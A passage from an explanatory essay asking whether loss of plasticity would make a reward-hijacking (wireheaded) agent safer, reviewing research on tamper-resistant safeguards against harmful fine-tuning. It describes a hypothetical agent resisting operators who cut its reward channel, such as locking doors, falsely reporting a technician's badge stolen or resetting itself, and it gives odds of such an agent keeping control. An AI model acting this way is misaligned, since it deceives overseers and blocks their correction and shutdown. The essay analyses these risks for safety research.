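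(1 − 1/κ)ᵗ

times its starting value. After 100 steps, this limit is about 0.003% of the starting value if κ is 10, but 90% if κ is 1,000.

Their method raises the condition number for the harmful task and lowers it for the original one. On house-price data, the condition number rose about 19-fold for the task that stood in for a harmful one and fell to about 5% of its earlier value for the original task. The theory covers only linear models, but the method also had some effect on image classifiers. Making one classifier resist learning to recognize types of car reduced its accuracy on its original task from 68.2% to 62.4%. In a classifier of a different design, accuracy on the original task rose slightly, from 81.8% to 82.8%.

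*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) applied a method similar to Henderson and colleagues' to a much larger language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The method, TAR, trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks of 64 steps. The researchers then tested the model against up to 26 attacks, most of them 500 steps long, meant to restore its knowledge in three hazardous fields. The table shows the percentage of multiple-choice questions answered correctly, where guessing would score 25%.

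| Field | Undefended model | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks (average) | General knowledge, undefended | General knowledge, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

On biosecurity, four other methods scored between 61% and 66% after the attacks, close to the undefended model. TAR did much better, but it reduced general knowledge by an average of 10.6 percentage points, and its resistance varied between attacks. It helped less with preserving a model's refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 63.9% of the time with TAR and 72.5% with ordinary refusal training.

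Later work makes more modest claims for such methods. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) point out that the formula above gives only an upper limit on the remaining distance, so a model with a high condition number can still learn a harmful task quickly if the task produces large gradients. They therefore also trained their model to have small gradients on harmful data.

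In one test, a model with ordinary safety training gave harmful answers to 23.9% of test prompts after fine-tuning on data that was one-fifth harmful. Raising the condition number reduced this to 20.1%, shrinking the gradients reduced it to 10.4%, and doing both reduced it to 3.7%. The protection weakened against attackers who trained harder, and Nguyen and colleagues conclude that their method slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it.

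These results support part of the case for safety by showing that a network can work well and still resist training towards particular targets. But the developers had examples of what they wanted to block, and they trained the model to preserve its other abilities. The model built by Nguyen and colleagues could still learn harmless tasks. It reached 93.5% on classifying the sentiment of reviews, compared with 93.9% for an ordinary model, and 88.5% on sorting news stories, compared with 84.1%. A long constant reward would not select what to block, so it would be an accident which abilities became hard to learn.

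The experiments also concern an outsider who changes a model's weights, not an agent that learns from its own experience. Henderson and colleagues distinguish their work from research on stopping an agent from learning to disable its off switch to keep collecting reward. An attacker can abandon a blocked model and train a fresh network instead, so there is no point in making the blocked model harder to train than a fresh one. A wireheaded agent may not have that option, so any further loss of plasticity could still limit what it can learn.

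### Old skills survive

Losing plasticity doesn't remove the skills an agent already has, such as locking the door when a visitor approaches, and this is the most obvious weakness in the case for safety. An agent that took control of its reward channel by outwitting its operators may already have most of the skills it needs to keep that control.

A supporter of the argument can reply that these skills are at least fixed, so operators can look for them in advance, and that a long constant reward may have worn some of them away. This reply is good for an agent that acts only from habit, but much weaker for one that plans or adapts in context, because such an agent can combine things it knows into a defence nobody has seen. For example, an agent that knows the technician needs a badge, and that it can message the security desk, could report the badge as stolen. It could do this without changing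 any weights, and tests on a copy might never have prompted it to try.

### Operators need plasticity too

After cutting the channel, the operators may want to train the agent to do its original task again or to accept interruptions, and both require a network that can still learn. Everitt and colleagues count preventing updates to the reward function as a form of reward tampering, and they connect it with corrigibility, the property of accepting correction. An agent with no plasticity could cause much the same problem without intending to resist, because its behaviour would stay the same after the operators updated its reward function.

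It would help if designers could block defensive learning and leave the rest alone, but the linear model used by Zheng and colleagues suggests that this may be difficult. In their model, someone trains a new final layer on top of fixed features with a squared error, and the Hessian is

H = θᵀKθ, with K = XᵀX.

Here X is the matrix of inputs, and θ is the set of weights that turn them into features. The formula does not include the targets. Suppose one set of training data teaches the agent to lock the door when it sees the technician (a target of 1), and another teaches it to open the door (a target of −1). Both sets contain the same camera images, so the condition number is the same, and a final layer that starts at zero would learn either behavior at the same speed.

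This example is derived from their formula. Zheng and colleagues make the related point that if the inputs of two datasets vary along the same directions in the same order of strength, no set of features can make one task as hard as possible and the other as easy as possible. The gradients that Nguyen and colleagues shrink do depend on the targets, so their approach might separate the two lessons, but it would need examples of the defensive behaviour in advance.

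The best reply is that operators don't need the old network to learn. They can reset it, add a new head, load an earlier copy, or switch the agent off. Lost plasticity would then hinder the agent more than it hindered them. But this holds only while the operators control the weights and the hardware, and a wireheaded agent has already taken over part of its machinery.

### Slower learning may be enough

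Many networks that have lost plasticity can still learn, but more slowly. Suppose a healthy agent needs 1,000 updates to learn a defence and a damaged one needs 100,000. At ten updates per second, the healthy agent takes 100 seconds and the damaged one takes nearly three hours. If the technician needs ten minutes to make the cut permanent, only the healthy agent learns the defence in time, but if the technician needs a whole day, both do.

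So a supporter of the argument could accept that the agent is merely slow and say that operators need only a delay. Tamirisa and colleagues accept a similar limit for their safeguards, which they design to withstand attackers with restricted computing power. But operators who rely on a delay have to know how long it will last, and a short test can mislead them. In an early version of TAR, the model learned to make the attacker's error extremely large for the first few steps, while the error at later steps stayed low. Anyone who tested that model for only a few steps would have thought it could not learn.

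Lost plasticity can also return through a reset, or possibly through ordinary training, as the recovery of Lyle's Pong agent suggests. An agent that could modify its own training code might be able to reset itself. Henderson and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could undo their block by resetting parts of the network, but note that this would destroy some of what made the model useful. A wireheaded agent that reset itself would also lose old skills.

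### Nobody could certify the loss

Operators who relied on lost plasticity would need evidence that the agent had lost it. Tests by Wang and colleagues showed that common indicators, such as the share of active neurons, are unreliable, and that a high condition number does not guarantee that plasticity is lost.

Operators could test the ability to relearn directly by cutting the reward channel of a copy in a simulation and seeing whether it learned to restore its reward. This would be better evidence than any measurement of the network, but it would cover only the situations they had thought to simulate. Tamirisa and colleagues added some of their 26 attacks after finding that those attacks broke earlier versions of the safeguard.

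Considerable doubt would remain even if the copy never learned a defence in simulation. Suppose operators simulated 26 randomly chosen ways of cutting the channel and it learned no defence in any of them. At 95% confidence, the agent might still learn one in up to about 11% of such situations. The simulations would also not show what it could learn with more time.

### Four agents when the channel is cut

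Whether lost plasticity changes the outcome depends on what the agent can already do. In the table, protective behaviour means any defence the agent can carry out without changing its weights, whether from habit, planning or in-context adaptation.

| Protective behaviour | Plasticity | When the threat appears | If the reward falls and the agent keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Kept | Defends the channel | Can learn a better defence |
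| Present | Lost | Defends the channel | Relies on the defences it can already produce |
| Absent | Kept | Carries on as before | May learn to restore the reward |
| Absent | Lost | Carries on as before | Does not learn to restore the reward, and may behave erratically |

Plasticity makes no difference when the threat first appears. It also makes no difference afterwards if the agent's first defence succeeds, or if the operators cut the channel so thoroughly that the agent cannot restore the reward.

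If an agent has no protective behaviour, its loss of plasticity matters only if a healthy agent in the same position could have learned a defence. The healthy agent would also end up without its reward if it had stopped training, could not act, or ran out of time before it found an action that restored some reward.

The agent with neither protective behaviour nor plasticity most clearly shows that an agent can be both safer and brittle. It won't learn to resist, but it may still be dangerous, because the large updates that follow a fall in reward could change its behaviour without improving it. If it controls a robot arm, those updates could cause a random movement that injures someone.

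If an agent already has a defence, losing plasticity matters when the operators can try repeatedly. Suppose they make up to five attempts, and a fixed defence has a 20% chance of stopping each one, independently of the others. The agent then has a 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, chance of keeping its channel through all five. If an agent with intact plasticity learns from each attempt and raises its success rate from 20% to 40%, 60%, 80% and finally 90%, its chance is about 3.5%, more than 100 times higher. But if the fixed defence works 95% of the time, the agent has a 77% chance of keeping its channel through all five attempts without learning anything.
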